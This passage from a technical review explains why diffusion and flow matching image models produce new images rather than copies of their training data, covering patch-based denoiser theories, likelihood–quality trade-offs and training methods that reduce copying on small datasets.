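The six values add up to −0.2, so the memorising optimum moves every pixel towards black and ends at the black training image. The local denoiser ends with three white pixels and three black ones, which is a new image.

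In a finished strip, each pixel has the majority colour of its patch, so no pixel can differ from both of its neighbours. Of the 64 possible strips, 20 satisfy this rule: the two training images and 18 new ones. The number of valid images grows exponentially with image size. With 3 × 3 patches and a 32 × 32 image (again with opposite edges joined), there are nearly 4.9 million valid patterns of vertical stripes alone.

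With richer training data, the two restrictions have different effects. A model that is only equivariant produces nothing but shifted copies of training images. If the model is only local, it can combine one person's eyes with another's mouth, but each feature must stay where it was in its original image. A model with both restrictions can put a patch anywhere. Many real networks fall between the last two cases because they pad the image with zeros, which indicate how close a patch is to the edge.

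*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the argument to discrete tokens, where the weights depend on how many tokens differ between two patches. There are $2^{784}$ possible black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels but only 512 possible 3 × 3 patches, so even a small training set can cover most of the patches that matter.

### How well the patch theory predicts real samples

Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the finished images. For small convolutional networks on four datasets, the median $r^2$ was about 0.9 or higher (0.90 to 0.95 for CIFAR-10), where 1 is a perfect match. The test is demanding because the formula must predict individual images. But they set the patch size at each noise level to match the trained network, so the test supports the rule for combining patches but not a prediction of patch size.

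The theory also reproduces some of the networks' mistakes. Models trained on pictures of clothing generate trousers with three legs, and in many cases the formula predicts the extra leg. Late in sampling, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so two parts of the image can each turn into a leg independently. Such images are new but do not match the true distribution.

Larger models usually include *attention* layers, which let distant parts of an image affect each other. For a CIFAR-10 model with attention, the median $r^2$ fell to 0.77, still above the 0.48 for the memorising optimum. In the largest group of samples, the network's image resembled the predicted patchwork but contained a more coherent object. Kamb and Ganguli leave a theory of attention's contribution for future work.

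Niedoba and colleagues independently built a similar denoiser, which averages the estimates from overlapping patches and compares each patch only with training patches from the same position. Its samples had an average SSCD similarity of 0.55 to those of trained networks, compared with 0.34 for the memorising optimum. The samples had the right overall structure, but small errors in the middle of sampling accumulated into visible flaws. Patch-based denoising therefore explains a large part of what networks do, but probably not all of it.

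### Does locality come from the network or the data?

*Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that networks learn locality from the correlations between pixels rather than getting it from convolution. The *Wiener filter*, the best linear denoiser, shows how this can happen. Suppose three pixels each have mean 0 and variance 1, the first two have a correlation of 0.9, and the third is unrelated to them. To denoise the first pixel at noise level 1, the filter takes a weighted sum of the three noisy values, with weights 0.37, 0.28 and 0. At noise level 0.1, the weights are 0.95, 0.04 and 0. In photographs, correlation falls with distance, so even without built-in convolution, the filter uses a patch that shrinks as the noise decreases, as trained networks do.

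Lukoianov and colleagues' strongest evidence is an experiment in which they changed the pixel statistics of a training set too slightly for anyone to see. Networks trained on the altered images became sensitive to distant pixels, in whatever pattern the researchers had chosen. They also found that the plain Wiener filter predicted a trained model's images better than recent theories based on modifying the memorising optimum. The best predictions came from Kamb and Ganguli's formula with patch shapes calculated from the data. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the mean and covariance account for much of the agreement between separately trained models.

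The network's architecture also affects whether a model produces anything new. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) trained variants of one convolutional network on the same 1,000 celebrity faces. They varied the number of *pooling* layers, which shrink the image inside the network and so widen the area of the input that can affect each output pixel. With the usual three pooling layers, the model generated fairly realistic new faces. With four, it mostly copied training faces, and with two, it generated badly distorted ones.

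They also show that the size of this area alone does not determine the outcome. A network with three pooling layers but fewer channels produced blurred samples. When they joined opposite edges of the image instead of surrounding it with zeros, facial features no longer appeared in their normal positions. Simpler networks without any locality could also avoid copying. Those with a hidden layer of 500 or 100 units produced new but less detailed faces, while one with 1,000 units reproduced the 1,000 training images.

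These results are compatible with Lukoianov and colleagues' experiments but not with their broader conclusion that the network's main role is to capture locality in the data. Correlations in the data determine which pixels are useful for denoising. With only 1,000 images, a network that can use a wider area of each image may use it to identify and copy individual faces, so the architecture matters most when data are scarce.

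### Harmonic patterns

Kadkhodaie and colleagues describe what networks learn in terms of patterns instead of patches. Near a given noisy image, a denoiser behaves approximately like a linear filter. It splits the image into a set of patterns, keeps some fraction of each and adds up the results. In their networks, the patterns are waves that follow the contours of each image and fill its smooth regions. They call this set a *geometry-adaptive harmonic basis*.

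Unlike the memorising optimum, a denoiser with a harmonic basis keeps many variations along contours and in smooth regions, even at low noise. Different starting noise can therefore lead to different details. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that this way of denoising is close to the best possible for images made of smooth regions and smooth edges.

To find out whether the waves come from the data, they trained networks on images that could vary in only a few ways. At low noise, the best denoiser for such images keeps only those variations. The networks also kept additional waves, although this made them less accurate. This is good evidence that the networks have some bias of their own, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which everything comes from the data. This bias may be another description of locality, since a filter that combines nearby pixels also favours smooth patterns, but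 the two theories make different predictions for data like these.

### Smoothing the log-density

A network that cannot reproduce every sharp change in the optimal score learns a smoother version. Since the score is the gradient of the log-density, averaging the score over nearby inputs amounts to averaging the log-density. According to Marion and Wu, Farghly and colleagues showed in 2025 that this smoothing adapts to the geometry of the data, so it favours the overall shape on which the data lie over the individual examples.

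Suppose the true distribution lies along a horizontal line in the plane, and the training points are at $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$. At noise level 0.1, the learned density has two narrow peaks, and its logarithm is about 49 lower midway between them. We can smooth this with a Gaussian of width 0.7 in two ways:

| | Spread above and below the line | Drop in log-density at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 0.1 | 49 |
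| Averaging the density | 0.71 | 0.3 |
| Averaging the log-density | 0.1 | 1.4 |

Averaging the density and averaging the log-density both fill the gap between the points, but averaging the density also moves samples off the line. Averaging the log-density avoids this because the log-density is a parabola in the vertical direction, and averaging a parabola only adds a constant. With photographs, averaging the density would give noisy copies, while averaging the log-density could give clean images between the training examples. More smoothing is not always better, because at a width of 1, averaging the log-density makes the midpoint the most likely point and samples cluster around it.

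Kaiser and Kollmann reproduce the generalisation gap with an error model that adds Gaussian uncertainty to every training point. This averages the density, so the error model cannot explain how generative models produce realistic new photographs.

### Is noise in the training targets responsible?

During training, the network's target for a noisy image is the one training image it was made from. The target therefore varies randomly around the average that the memorising optimum would output. Vastola (2025) attributes much of the models' ability to generalise to this randomness, and calls the effect "generalization through variance".

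Bertrand and colleagues dispute this for images, because a single training image dominates the target much earlier in the flow than in two dimensions, and after that the target hardly varies. They also trained flow matching models on CIFAR-10 and celebrity faces with less random targets. Each target was a weighted average of the original image and randomly selected others, up to 1,000 images in total. FID did not get worse on training or held-out images, and it improved slightly as the averages included more images.

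This is fairly strong evidence that the randomness is not the main cause, but the experiment has two weaknesses. FID is a poor test for copying, so it cannot confirm that the samples were equally new. The targets were also only approximate. If only one other image in 50,000 is a plausible alternative, a random selection of 999 includes it about 2% of the time, and the target usually stays as random as before. This matters most just before a single image dominates the target, close to the stage that determines whether a sample is new. The randomness explanation may still hold for data with few dimensions.

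### Sampling paths that leave the training region

The training loss evaluates a denoiser only on noisy versions of training images. In high dimensions, these inputs cover a tiny part of the space. For a CIFAR-10 image with noise of level 0.2, almost all noisy versions are at a distance of 10.5 to 11.7 from the original. A new picture that differs from its nearest training image by 0.2 in each of its 3,072 values would, with the same noise added, be about 15.7 from that image, so training almost never includes inputs like it.

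Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) call the consequence *selective underfitting*. As Kaiser and Kollmann summarise it, better models match the optimal score more closely on inputs they are likely to meet in training, and less closely elsewhere. Once a sampling path leaves the training region, the loss no longer forces the network to move it towards a copy of a training example, so the path depends on how the network extends what it learned.

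Niedoba and colleagues' results suggest how a network can have low training error at low noise and still generate new samples. At noise levels below 1, a fairly small patch of a noisy training image is usually enough to identify the original. A denoiser that uses only patches can therefore match the optimal, memorising denoiser almost exactly on the training inputs. During sampling, the patches may match different training images, so the two denoisers' outputs differ, and the networks' outputs are closer to those of the patch denoiser.

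Selective underfitting cannot be the full explanation, because at the middle noise levels the networks also miss the optimum on noisy training images. These errors probably move the sampling path away from the training region in the first place.

### How much information leads to copying?

Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, generalise the patch theory to any restriction on what a denoiser may use. For each pixel, their model receives limited information $C$ about the noisy image, such as a patch, and averages over the training images that could have produced it. If $I$ is the mutual information between $C$ and the clean image, then for large datasets and high-dimensional $C$ the model copies when

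$$I>\ln N,$$

and generalises when $I$ is smaller. The reason is that picking one image out of $N$ takes $\ln N$ nats. With less information than that, many training images remain plausible, and the model has to average over them.

If pixel values were independent Gaussians with standard deviation $s$, each would provide $\tfrac12\ln(1+s^2/\sigma^2)$ nats of information at noise level $\sigma$. For $s=0.5$ and $\sigma=1$, that is 0.11 nats per pixel. With 1,000 grey images, a patch could then contain up to 61 pixels before copying begins, so the largest square patch would be 7 × 7. With 50,000 images it would be 9 × 9. At noise level 0.5, the limit for 1,000 images would fall to 4 × 4. When the patch is the whole image, this calculation gives Biroli and colleagues' formula for the collapse time. Real pixels are correlated, so each provides less information and the patches can be larger.

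Patches should be close to this limit. In an example from Hunt and colleagues at noise level 1, 7 × 7 patches denoised best. With 15 × 15 patches, the model restored a training image perfectly but a held-out image badly, and with 5 × 5 patches it restored both poorly.

This helps explain why models need so much less data than the memorising optimum. As images get larger, a denoiser needs larger patches at high noise, but each pixel provides less information at that noise level. Hunt and colleagues calculate that the required $\ln N$ grows only as the image's side length to the power $\epsilon$, which is typically between 0.1 and 0.3 for natural images. With $\epsilon=0.2$, if 1,000 images were enough at one size, about 2,800 would be enough at twice the width and height. That many images would let the denoiser use patches of a helpful size without copying, but would not guarantee good samples.

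The theory locates the transition exactly for these simplified models, and calculations on CIFAR-10 and celebrity faces agree with it. How well the theory applies to real networks depends on how closely they resemble the models. For U-Nets with attention and for transformers, the median $r^2$ between predicted and generated images peaked at about 0.9 after 10 to 30 passes through the training data, then slowly declined. Kamb and Ganguli's lower figure for a model with attention came from a fully trained network, so training time may explain some of the difference.

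### Which explanations can be true together?

Marion and Wu point out that the architecture determines which functions a network can represent, and the optimiser determines which of those it learns. Most of the explanations are therefore compatible. The timing of Hunt and colleagues' match suggests that networks first learn something close to a local denoiser, which already removes most of the training error. Limited capacity or stopping training early keeps them from getting much closer to the memorising optimum, and selective underfitting lets them produce new images even when their training error is low. Log-density smoothing and harmonic patterns describe how a network fills the gaps between examples, and neither rules out the use of patches.

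The theories disagree about causes. Bertrand and colleagues' experiments make it unlikely that target noise is the main reason image models generalise. Pixel correlations explain the size and shape of the patches better than convolution does, but they do not explain the extra waves that Kadkhodaie and colleagues found, or why a fourth pooling layer makes a model produce copies instead of new faces. None of these theories yet explains how large models keep distant parts of an image consistent, which a faithful new sample needs as much as realistic patches.

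## Why do sample quality, held-out likelihood and memorisation pull apart?

A network that avoids the memorising optimum can still generate poor samples or have a poor held-out likelihood, because sample quality, likelihood and copying each depend on a different aspect of the model's distribution. Sample quality depends on where the model puts most of its probability. Held-out likelihood depends on how much probability the model gives each unseen example, even if that is a tiny share of the total. Copying depends on how much probability lies close to the training examples.

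### Bad samples with a good likelihood

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, demonstrate this with a mixture of two models. Suppose $p$ is a good model of CIFAR-10 images and $q$ produces white noise. The mixture draws from $p$ 1% of the time and from $q$ otherwise, so 99% of its samples are noise. But the density it gives to any image is at least $0.01\,p(x)$, so

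$$\log\left[0.01\,p(x)+0.99\,q(x)\right]\ge\log p(x)-\log 100 .$$

The mixture loses at most 4.61 nats per image compared with $p$. Spread over 3,072 values, that is 0.002 bits per dimension, which is too little to notice when comparing image models that can differ by thousands of nats. The argument works only in high dimensions. In the one-dimensional kernel example, 4.61 nats is more than the difference between the good width and the blurred one.

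The reverse case is a store of training images with imperceptible noise, which has convincing samples and a very poor held-out likelihood, like the narrow kernel estimate. Theis and colleagues also mix the good model with such a store:

| Model | Realistic samples | Copies | Loss in held-out log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model | All | None | 0 |
| 1% good model, 99% noise | 1% | None | At most 4.61 nats |
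| 1% good model, 99% training images | All | 99% | At most 4.61 nats |
| Training images only | All | All | Unlimited as the added noise shrinks |

The third row shows that a model with a good held-out likelihood can still copy heavily, because the score uses a logarithm. The penalty for giving a real image almost no probability has no limit, but wasting 99% of the probability elsewhere lowers an image's log-likelihood by only $\log 100$.

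Likelihood can still be a useful measure for some purposes. Theis and colleagues point out that the mixture with noise could still fill in a missing part of a photograph. The noise model gives the visible part such a low probability that the good model determines what goes in the missing part.

### Quality and likelihood depend on different noise levels

In real diffusion models, much of the conflict between sample quality and likelihood comes from how the training loss weights different noise levels. The likelihood bound's $1/\sigma^3$ weighting emphasises low noise levels, where the model adjusts fine pixel detail, but an image's overall content forms at high noise levels.

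Song and colleagues compared models trained with this *likelihood weighting* with models trained with the usual weighting. On CIFAR-10, the NLL of their basic model improved from 3.16 to 3.06 bits per dimension, while FID got worse, from 3.98 to 5.18. When they also sampled the most heavily weighted noise levels more often, to make the training loss less erratic, NLL improved to 2.95 and FID rose to 6.03. They saw no obvious difference in the pictures. The two measures don't always move in opposite directions, though. With the usual weighting, changing how the model adds noise improved NLL to 2.99 and FID to 3.20.

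Kim, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Soft Truncation*, varied the smallest noise level used in training:

| Smallest noise level | NLL (bits per dimension) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.95 | 6.95 |
| 0.001 | 3.04 | 7.04 |
| 0.0001 | 2.99 | 8.17 |
| 0.00001 | 2.97 | 8.29 |

Most of the improvement in likelihood barely raised FID, but the last small gains raised it much more. To find where in the denoising process the networks had become worse, the researchers used the last three to remove noise down to level 1, then finished every image with one shared network. The FIDs were 6.84, 8.04 and 8.29, almost the same as before. So the extra training on very low noise had made the networks worse at high noise.

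If so, using a separate network for each range of noise should avoid the conflict. In *Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts* (2025), Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues tested this without any retraining. They started sampling with Karras and colleagues' model, which produces good images, and switched to a model trained for likelihood once little noise was left.

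| Model | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-10 FID | ImageNet NLL | ImageNet FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for quality | 3.21 | 2.02 | 4.04 | 7.38 |
| Trained for likelihood | 2.64 | 9.37 | 3.72 | 9.85 |
| Combined | 2.63 | 2.01 | 3.72 | 6.58 |

On CIFAR-10, the switch came at a noise level of about 0.035, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.5 for the pixel values. This is strong evidence that a model can have both good sample quality and a good likelihood. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) reports that models with better likelihoods often have slightly worse FIDs, but this pattern reflects how researchers usually train them.

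### Guidance

*Guidance* changes the samples without changing the training loss. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), a network learns one score for images with a given label, $s(x|c)$, and another for images in general, $s(x)$. The sampler then exaggerates the difference between them:

$$s_{\text{guided}}=s(x|c)+w\left[s(x|c)-s(x)\right].$$

This pushes samples towards images that are typical of the label and away from images that would also fit other labels. Marion and Wu describe the effect as better perceptual quality and worse likelihood.

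Suppose, for example, that the images with one label follow a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, and all images together follow a Gaussian with the same mean but variance 4. With $w=1$, the guided score is that of a Gaussian with variance $1/(2-\tfrac14)\approx0.57$. Samples gather near the centre of the class, so fewer of them look odd. But unusual real images get too little probability, and the held-out NLL rises by about 0.14 bits per dimension.

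Guidance also trades one measure of sample quality, FID, against another, the Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier recognises the images confidently. Strong guidance makes the samples recognisable but too uniform, so FID can get worse along with likelihood.

### Held-out loss can fall while samples move towards the training data

The mixture with 99% training images was built by hand. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) show that a milder version of the same thing happens in ordinary training. They trained 15 networks on separate sets of 1,024 CelebA portraits, in greyscale at 32 × 32 pixels. Throughout training, they gave every pair of networks the same noise and measured how much the resulting images differed.

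The images were most alike around epoch 620, when most pairs were nearly identical. The held-out loss reached its minimum around epoch 1,333. Between these epochs, the networks got better at denoising unseen faces, but the images they generated became less alike. The average memorised fraction, with the usual threshold of 1/3, stayed below 0.1% at every checkpoint, so hardly any samples were copies.

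They call this period *biased generalisation*. "Bias" here means that samples are closer to the training data than fresh draws would be, not the shared error that statisticians call bias. Splitting the held-out error into shared error and variance still helps explain the result. For example, if the shared error falls from 10 to 6 while the variance rises from 1 to 3, the held-out error falls from 11 to 9. The disagreement is twice the variance, so it rises from 2 to 6.

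Two networks could disagree because each is moving towards its own training images, or because they are drifting apart at random. To distinguish these explanations, Garnier-Brun and colleagues gave pairs of networks noisy portraits that one of the two had trained on, and others that neither had seen. Until about epoch 620, the networks disagreed equally on both kinds. The levels of disagreement then separated, with a clear gap by the time the held-out loss reached its minimum. This is good evidence that the denoisers depended on their training portraits. The evidence that the generated faces also depended on them is weaker, because it consists of examples that resemble the nearest training face.

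### A check with a known distribution

The best possible denoiser for real faces is unknown, so Garnier-Brun and colleagues repeated the study with artificial sequences of 16 symbols. Each sequence starts as one symbol, and in each of four rounds every symbol turns into two according to fixed rules. Symbols close together generally share a more recent ancestor than symbols far apart. For these sequences, an algorithm called belief propagation calculates the best denoiser exactly.

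They trained transformers on 12,000 sequences and ran two checks on the samples:

- At each checkpoint, they generated 50,000 sequences and found how closely each matched its nearest training sequence. They did the same for 50,000 fresh sequences. The two sets of results agreed best well before the held-out loss reached its minimum, and from then on the generated sequences moved too close to the training set.
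- They added noise to a sequence and let the model restore it. At the minimum of the held-out loss, the model recovered training sequences more often than unseen ones. At the earlier checkpoint there was no clear difference.

A single uncertain symbol shows how both changes can happen together. Suppose the noisy sequence leaves a 60% chance that the symbol was A and a 40% chance that it was B, and in the training sequence it was A. Early in training, the model assigns A a probability of 50%, for an expected loss on fresh data of 0.693. Later it assigns A 65%, and the loss falls to 0.678. The model's estimate is now closer to the true probability, but it is too confident in A, the symbol from the training sequence. Assigning A 60% would give the lowest possible expected loss, 0.673.

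Garnier-Brun and colleagues attribute the timing to the order in which networks learn, with short-range rules before long-range ones. A training set contains so many examples of the short-range rules that networks trained on different sets learn the same ones. If there is too little data to learn the long-range rules properly, the network approximates them from the particular sequences it was trained on, and the approximation still helps somewhat on new sequences.

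The results at different dataset sizes support this explanation. With 12,000 sequences, the networks first came close to a denoiser that ignores the highest level of rules, and their outputs began to diverge only after that. With 5,000, they came closest to a denoiser that ignores two levels, and the biased period was longer. With 70,000, they approached the exact denoiser and the bias was negligible.

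The effect also occurs without neural networks. Garnier-Brun and colleagues also built a model by smoothing the training sequences directly, much like a kernel density estimate. At the amount of smoothing with the lowest held-out loss, its samples were already too close to the training set. Meehan and colleagues' test indicated slight copying of handwritten digits at the kernel width with the best held-out likelihood. The same effect may explain that result, which would mean the test was right.

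For private data, stopping training at the lowest held-out loss therefore does not guarantee that the model's samples are independent of individual training examples. These experiments do not measure how much a stranger could learn about a person from such samples.

### A poor held-out loss without copying

The opposite can also happen. Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, analyse a kernel model that behaves like a very wide network whose internal features stay fixed. The number of examples grows in proportion to the dimension $d$, and training goes through three stages:

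1. In a time proportional to $d$, the model learns the covariance of the data, and its held-out error reaches a minimum.
2. In a time that grows as a higher power of $d$, its training loss falls almost to zero. It now restores noisy training examples accurately, but its guess for nearly any other noisy input is simply the mean of the data.
3. In a time that grows faster than any power of $d$, it reaches the memorising optimum and produces copies.

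In the second stage, the model fits each training example with a narrow bump around it. Sampling paths almost never enter these bumps, so the samples follow a Gaussian distribution and are neither copies nor faithful to the data. In the third stage, the held-out error doubles. Guessing the mean gives a squared error equal to the variance of the data, and guessing an unrelated training example gives twice that.

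The proof that sampling paths miss the bumps covers only the beginning of the second stage. The model also can't generate anything more complicated than a Gaussian at these dataset sizes, so it is a poor guide to what good image generators produce. But it does show that a model can have a large gap between training and held-out loss without copying its training data.

### Quality gained by copying

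Bamberger and colleagues measure all three properties in flow matching models. They count a sample as memorised if its nearest-neighbour ratio is below a threshold (0.2 in most experiments), and average the share of copies over the training points. They use held-out NLL to measure what they call generalisation. For quality, they use the distance from samples to the true shape where it is known, and other measures such as FID elsewhere.

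In one experiment, a model was trained on eight points from each of two circles of different sizes, and no single stopping time suited both circles. For about the first 10,000 epochs, its samples covered both circles but were imprecise. They then became more precise, and by epoch 40,000 the model had learned the small circle. But on the large circle, where the training points are farther apart, its samples had collapsed onto those points.

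Their alternative, *carré du champ flow matching*, ends each training path at a training example plus a little noise, stretched along the directions in which neighbouring examples lie:

1. Find the nearest neighbours of each training example $y$, giving closer ones more weight.
2. Calculate their covariance matrix $\Gamma$, which describes the local shape of the data.
3. Keep only the main directions, and shrink the matrix so that the noise has a standard deviation of at most about a third of the distance to the nearest neighbour. Isolated points have a lower limit.
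4. Train the flow as usual, but on the path

$$x_t=t\,y+\left[(1-t)I+t\,\Gamma^{1/2}\right]x_0 .$$

At $t=1$, this leaves $y+\Gamma^{1/2}x_0$, so a model that exactly minimises the training loss samples from a kernel density estimate, with a stretched Gaussian on each example, instead of copying the examples. For training points at $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$, the noise is horizontal, with a standard deviation of up to 0.67. It fills the gap between the points without moving samples off the line through them.

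Bamberger and colleagues compared the two methods on small samples of points from a laser scan of Mount Rainier. Lower is better in the last three columns:

| Points | Flow matching | Epochs | Distance to surface | Held-out NLL | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Ordinary | 4,000 | 105 | 2.26 | 5.1% |
| 40 | Ordinary | 16,000 | 65 | 3.50 | 32.4% |
| 40 | Carré du champ | 4,000 | 122 | 1.92 | 3.2% |
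| 40 | Carré du champ | 16,000 | 101 | 2.23 | 7.5% |
| 80 | Ordinary | 4,000 | 116 | 1.51 | 2.1% |
| 80 | Ordinary | 16,000 | 56 | 2.16 | 15.4% |
| 80 | Carré du champ | 4,000 | 122 | 1.52 | 1.8% |
| 80 | Carré du champ | 16,000 | 72 | 1.66 | 6.5% |

At the same epoch, ordinary flow matching always stays closer to the surface and the new method always copies less, so it is fairer to compare them at equal sample quality. With 40 points, the new method after 16,000 epochs is about as good as ordinary flow matching after 4,000, so stopping ordinary training early would have worked as well. With 80 points, the new method does better. At a distance of 72 from the surface, it has an NLL of 1.66 and 6.5% copies, while interpolating linearly between the two results for ordinary flow matching gives about 2.0 and 12%.

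The benefit was clearer for models trained on 2,000 sequences from recordings of walking fruit flies. Longer ordinary training improved quality but increased copying and held-out NLL. The stretched noise improved all three measures, while adding equal noise in every direction did not improve the trade-off between them. The ordinary model copied mainly slow, varied movements, which had few similar examples.

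The method also helped with small sets of images. After 5,000 epochs on 1,000 celebrity faces, FID was 10.9 instead of 13.1, and held-out NLL was 6.48 instead of 6.68. On CIFAR-10 subsets of up to a few thousand images, the ordinary model eventually memorised nearly all the training points, while the new method memorised a few per cent. The new method also had better FID and NLL late in training. With larger subsets, or earlier in training, the two methods scored about the same on both measures.

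The counts may miss some copies, because the added noise alone can move a sample past the threshold. A sample a quarter of the way from one training example to its neighbour has a distance ratio of 1/3, so it is not counted as a copy at the 0.2 threshold. The gains in FID and NLL suggest that the method does more than disguise copies, but training two models on separate data would test this more directly.

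### Is the trade-off a law?

The severity of the trade-off depends on the method. Using two networks removed most of the conflict between quality and likelihood, and shaping the noise reduced copying at a given level of quality. Tracking one model through training therefore does not show the best balance that other methods could achieve.

Scarce data probably still limits how well a model can generate realistic samples without copying. Bamberger and colleagues tested this with tori, which generalise the circle to more dimensions. As the dimension rose, ordinary flow matching kept its quality by copying almost the whole training set. The new method kept copying low, but needed more and more training points to reach the same quality. A model can copy realistic samples from any amount of data, but to make new ones it needs enough data to learn what lies between the examples. None of these experiments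 measures the limit for the best possible method.

### Do memorisation and generalisation exclude each other?

Garnier-Brun and colleagues describe memorisation and generalisation as "orthogonal" axes, which seems to contradict Marion and Wu's view that they are incompatible. Much of this dispute is about definitions. A model that fully memorises its training data produces no new samples, so by definition it cannot generalise in Marion and Wu's sense.

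Garnier-Brun and colleagues treat memorisation as a matter of degree, counting any unusual closeness to the training data, and judge generalisation mainly by held-out loss. Under these definitions, a model can memorise and generalise at the same time. Theis and colleagues' mixture is an extreme case, since 99% of its samples are copies of training data and its likelihood is still excellent. The definitions show only that this overlap is possible, but Garnier-Brun and colleagues' experiments show that trained networks go through a period when it occurs.

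"Orthogonal" still seems too strong, because memorisation and generalisation are not independent. If a model moves its last 1% of probability onto the training examples, its held-out likelihood collapses. In the experiments with artificial sequences, more data both reduced the bias and brought the model closer to the true distribution. Memorisation and generalisation are not simple opposites either, since Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues' model neither copies nor generalises in its second stage.

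## Which methods reduce copying on small datasets, and at what cost?

The simplest way to reduce copying is to stop training earlier. Other methods change the noise levels on which the network trains, the network itself, or the data. Most of these methods keep the network from reaching the memorising optimum, and any of them can make the samples worse if taken too far.

### Choosing when to stop

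Early stopping relies on a period in training when the samples are already good and copying has not begun, as in Bonnaire et al.'s runs. The right step to stop at is hard to find.

*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes the same CIFAR-10 experiments as Favero and colleagues' paper. Its stopping rule uses 1,024 held-out images, and copying begins at about the step where the held-out loss separates from the training loss. Someone with 500 scans cannot hold out that many, and holding out even 100 makes copying start earlier because the training set is smaller. By Bonnaire et al.'s figures, samples become good at about step 100,000, and copying starts at step 150,000 for 500 images but at step 120,000 for 400. Holding out a fifth of the data would therefore shorten the useful period from 50,000 steps to 20,000. One solution is to find the stopping step with 100 scans held out, then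 retrain on all 500 for the same number of steps. That should be safe, since copying starts later with more data.

A small held-out set also gives a noisy loss. If the denoising errors of individual scans have a standard deviation of 30% of their mean, the average over 100 scans is uncertain by about 3%, which could hide the first rise in loss. Using the same scans and noise at every checkpoint removes much of this uncertainty, because a scan that is hard to denoise at one checkpoint is usually hard at the next. It does not help if the held-out scans are unrepresentative, which is one reason Sterling and colleagues consider early stopping hard to time.

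The held-out loss can keep falling while copying rises, as it did in Sule and colleagues' ImageNet experiments. They also suggest stopping when the gap between training and held-out curvature passes a chosen threshold, rather than waiting for the gap to peak, but the right threshold for a new dataset is unknown. It is probably safer to also generate a few hundred samples at each checkpoint and check them for copies.

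### One stopping time for uneven data

A single stopping time can be too late for one part of the data and too early for another, as with Bamberger and colleagues' two circles. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* works out the order in which a random-features model trained on Gaussian clusters learns and memorises each class. Variance has the largest effect, with the model generalising on high-variance classes first and also memorising them first. The number of examples in each class has a smaller effect but can reverse the order. Differences in variance can also shorten the period between generalisation and copying for the whole dataset, especially if the high-variance class is the rarer one. Networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, showed qualitatively similar behaviour.

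Two other findings about which examples are most at risk of being copied seem contradictory but could both be true. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* finds that models preferentially copy isolated training points, and that copying persists longest in sparse regions as the dataset grows. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* finds that models copy common examples first. The first result is mainly about how much data a region needs to prevent copying, and the second is about when copying starts during training. The second also comes from artificial grammars, where "common" means probable under the grammar's rules, not surrounded by similar images. In either case, an overall memorised fraction can hide heavy copying of one group, so copies are worth counting separately for each class or diagnosis.

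### Copying forms at intermediate noise

Early stopping treats all noise levels alike. Dodson and colleagues investigated which of them cause copying. They took one network trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and another trained on 50,000, and swapped one for the other during part of the sampling process. The table shows the share of copies among 256 samples:

| Noise levels given to the other network | Mainly the 1,000-image network | Mainly the 50,000-image network |
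|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | 0% |
| Above 8.4 | 93.0% | 0% |
| 0.14 to 8.4 | 0% | 92.2% |
| Below 0.14 | 91.0% | 0% |

Whether the sampler copied depended on which network handled the intermediate noise levels. Bertrand and colleagues also found, using a hybrid sampler, that these levels were decisive.

In a second test, Dodson and colleagues added noise to unseen images, denoised them in a single step and checked whether the results were copies of training images. For the network trained on 1,000 images, the share of copies peaked at about 26% between noise levels of 1.1 and 5.3, and dropped almost to zero at very low noise. The memorising optimum, by contrast, returns a training image nearly every time at noise levels below 0.3.

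In their explanation, two conditions must hold at once. The memorising optimum must put nearly all its weight on one training image, which happens when the noise is low enough. The sampler's inputs must also resemble the noisy images used in training, which happens when the noise is high enough.

The second condition depends on the thin shell around each training image that contains nearly all its noisy versions. The *shell coverage* is the probability that a noisy version of a new image falls inside at least one of these shells. For example, if a new CIFAR-10 image is at a distance of 16 from its nearest training image, almost none of its noisy versions fall inside that training image's shell at noise level 0.5, using Dodson and colleagues' definition of the shell. About half do at level 1, and about 99% at level 2.

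At low noise, new images rarely fall inside the shells, so with selective underfitting the network need not copy. At high noise, the shells cover nearly everything, but the optimum averages over many training images. Both conditions for copying hold only in a range of noise levels between these extremes, which the paper calls the "danger zone".

### Training with a gap in the noise levels

To reduce copying, Dodson and colleagues train the network on all noise levels except those in the danger zone. The network still has to denoise at those levels during sampling, so it relies on what it learned from the levels on either side. This is an extreme form of early stopping, applied to only some noise levels.

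They tested it on 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of cars, leaving out noise levels from 1 to 5. They also tested Yoon and colleagues' *dummy class*, which adds 2,000 images of pure noise to the training set under a separate label. Each model trained for 40,000 iterations:

| Training method | Copies | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.8% | 3.72 |
| Dummy class | 9.0% | 2.58 |
| Gap from 1 to 5 | 0.7% | 2.35 |

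Copying fell by a large amount, and FID improved too. But the reference images for FID were CIFAR-10's 5,000 training cars, which would include the 2,000 used to train the models. That should favour a model that copies, so the better score with the gap is more impressive, but it is not a test against unseen cars. The scores are also unusually low for estimates from only 1,024 samples, so they are safer to compare with each other than with FIDs from other papers.

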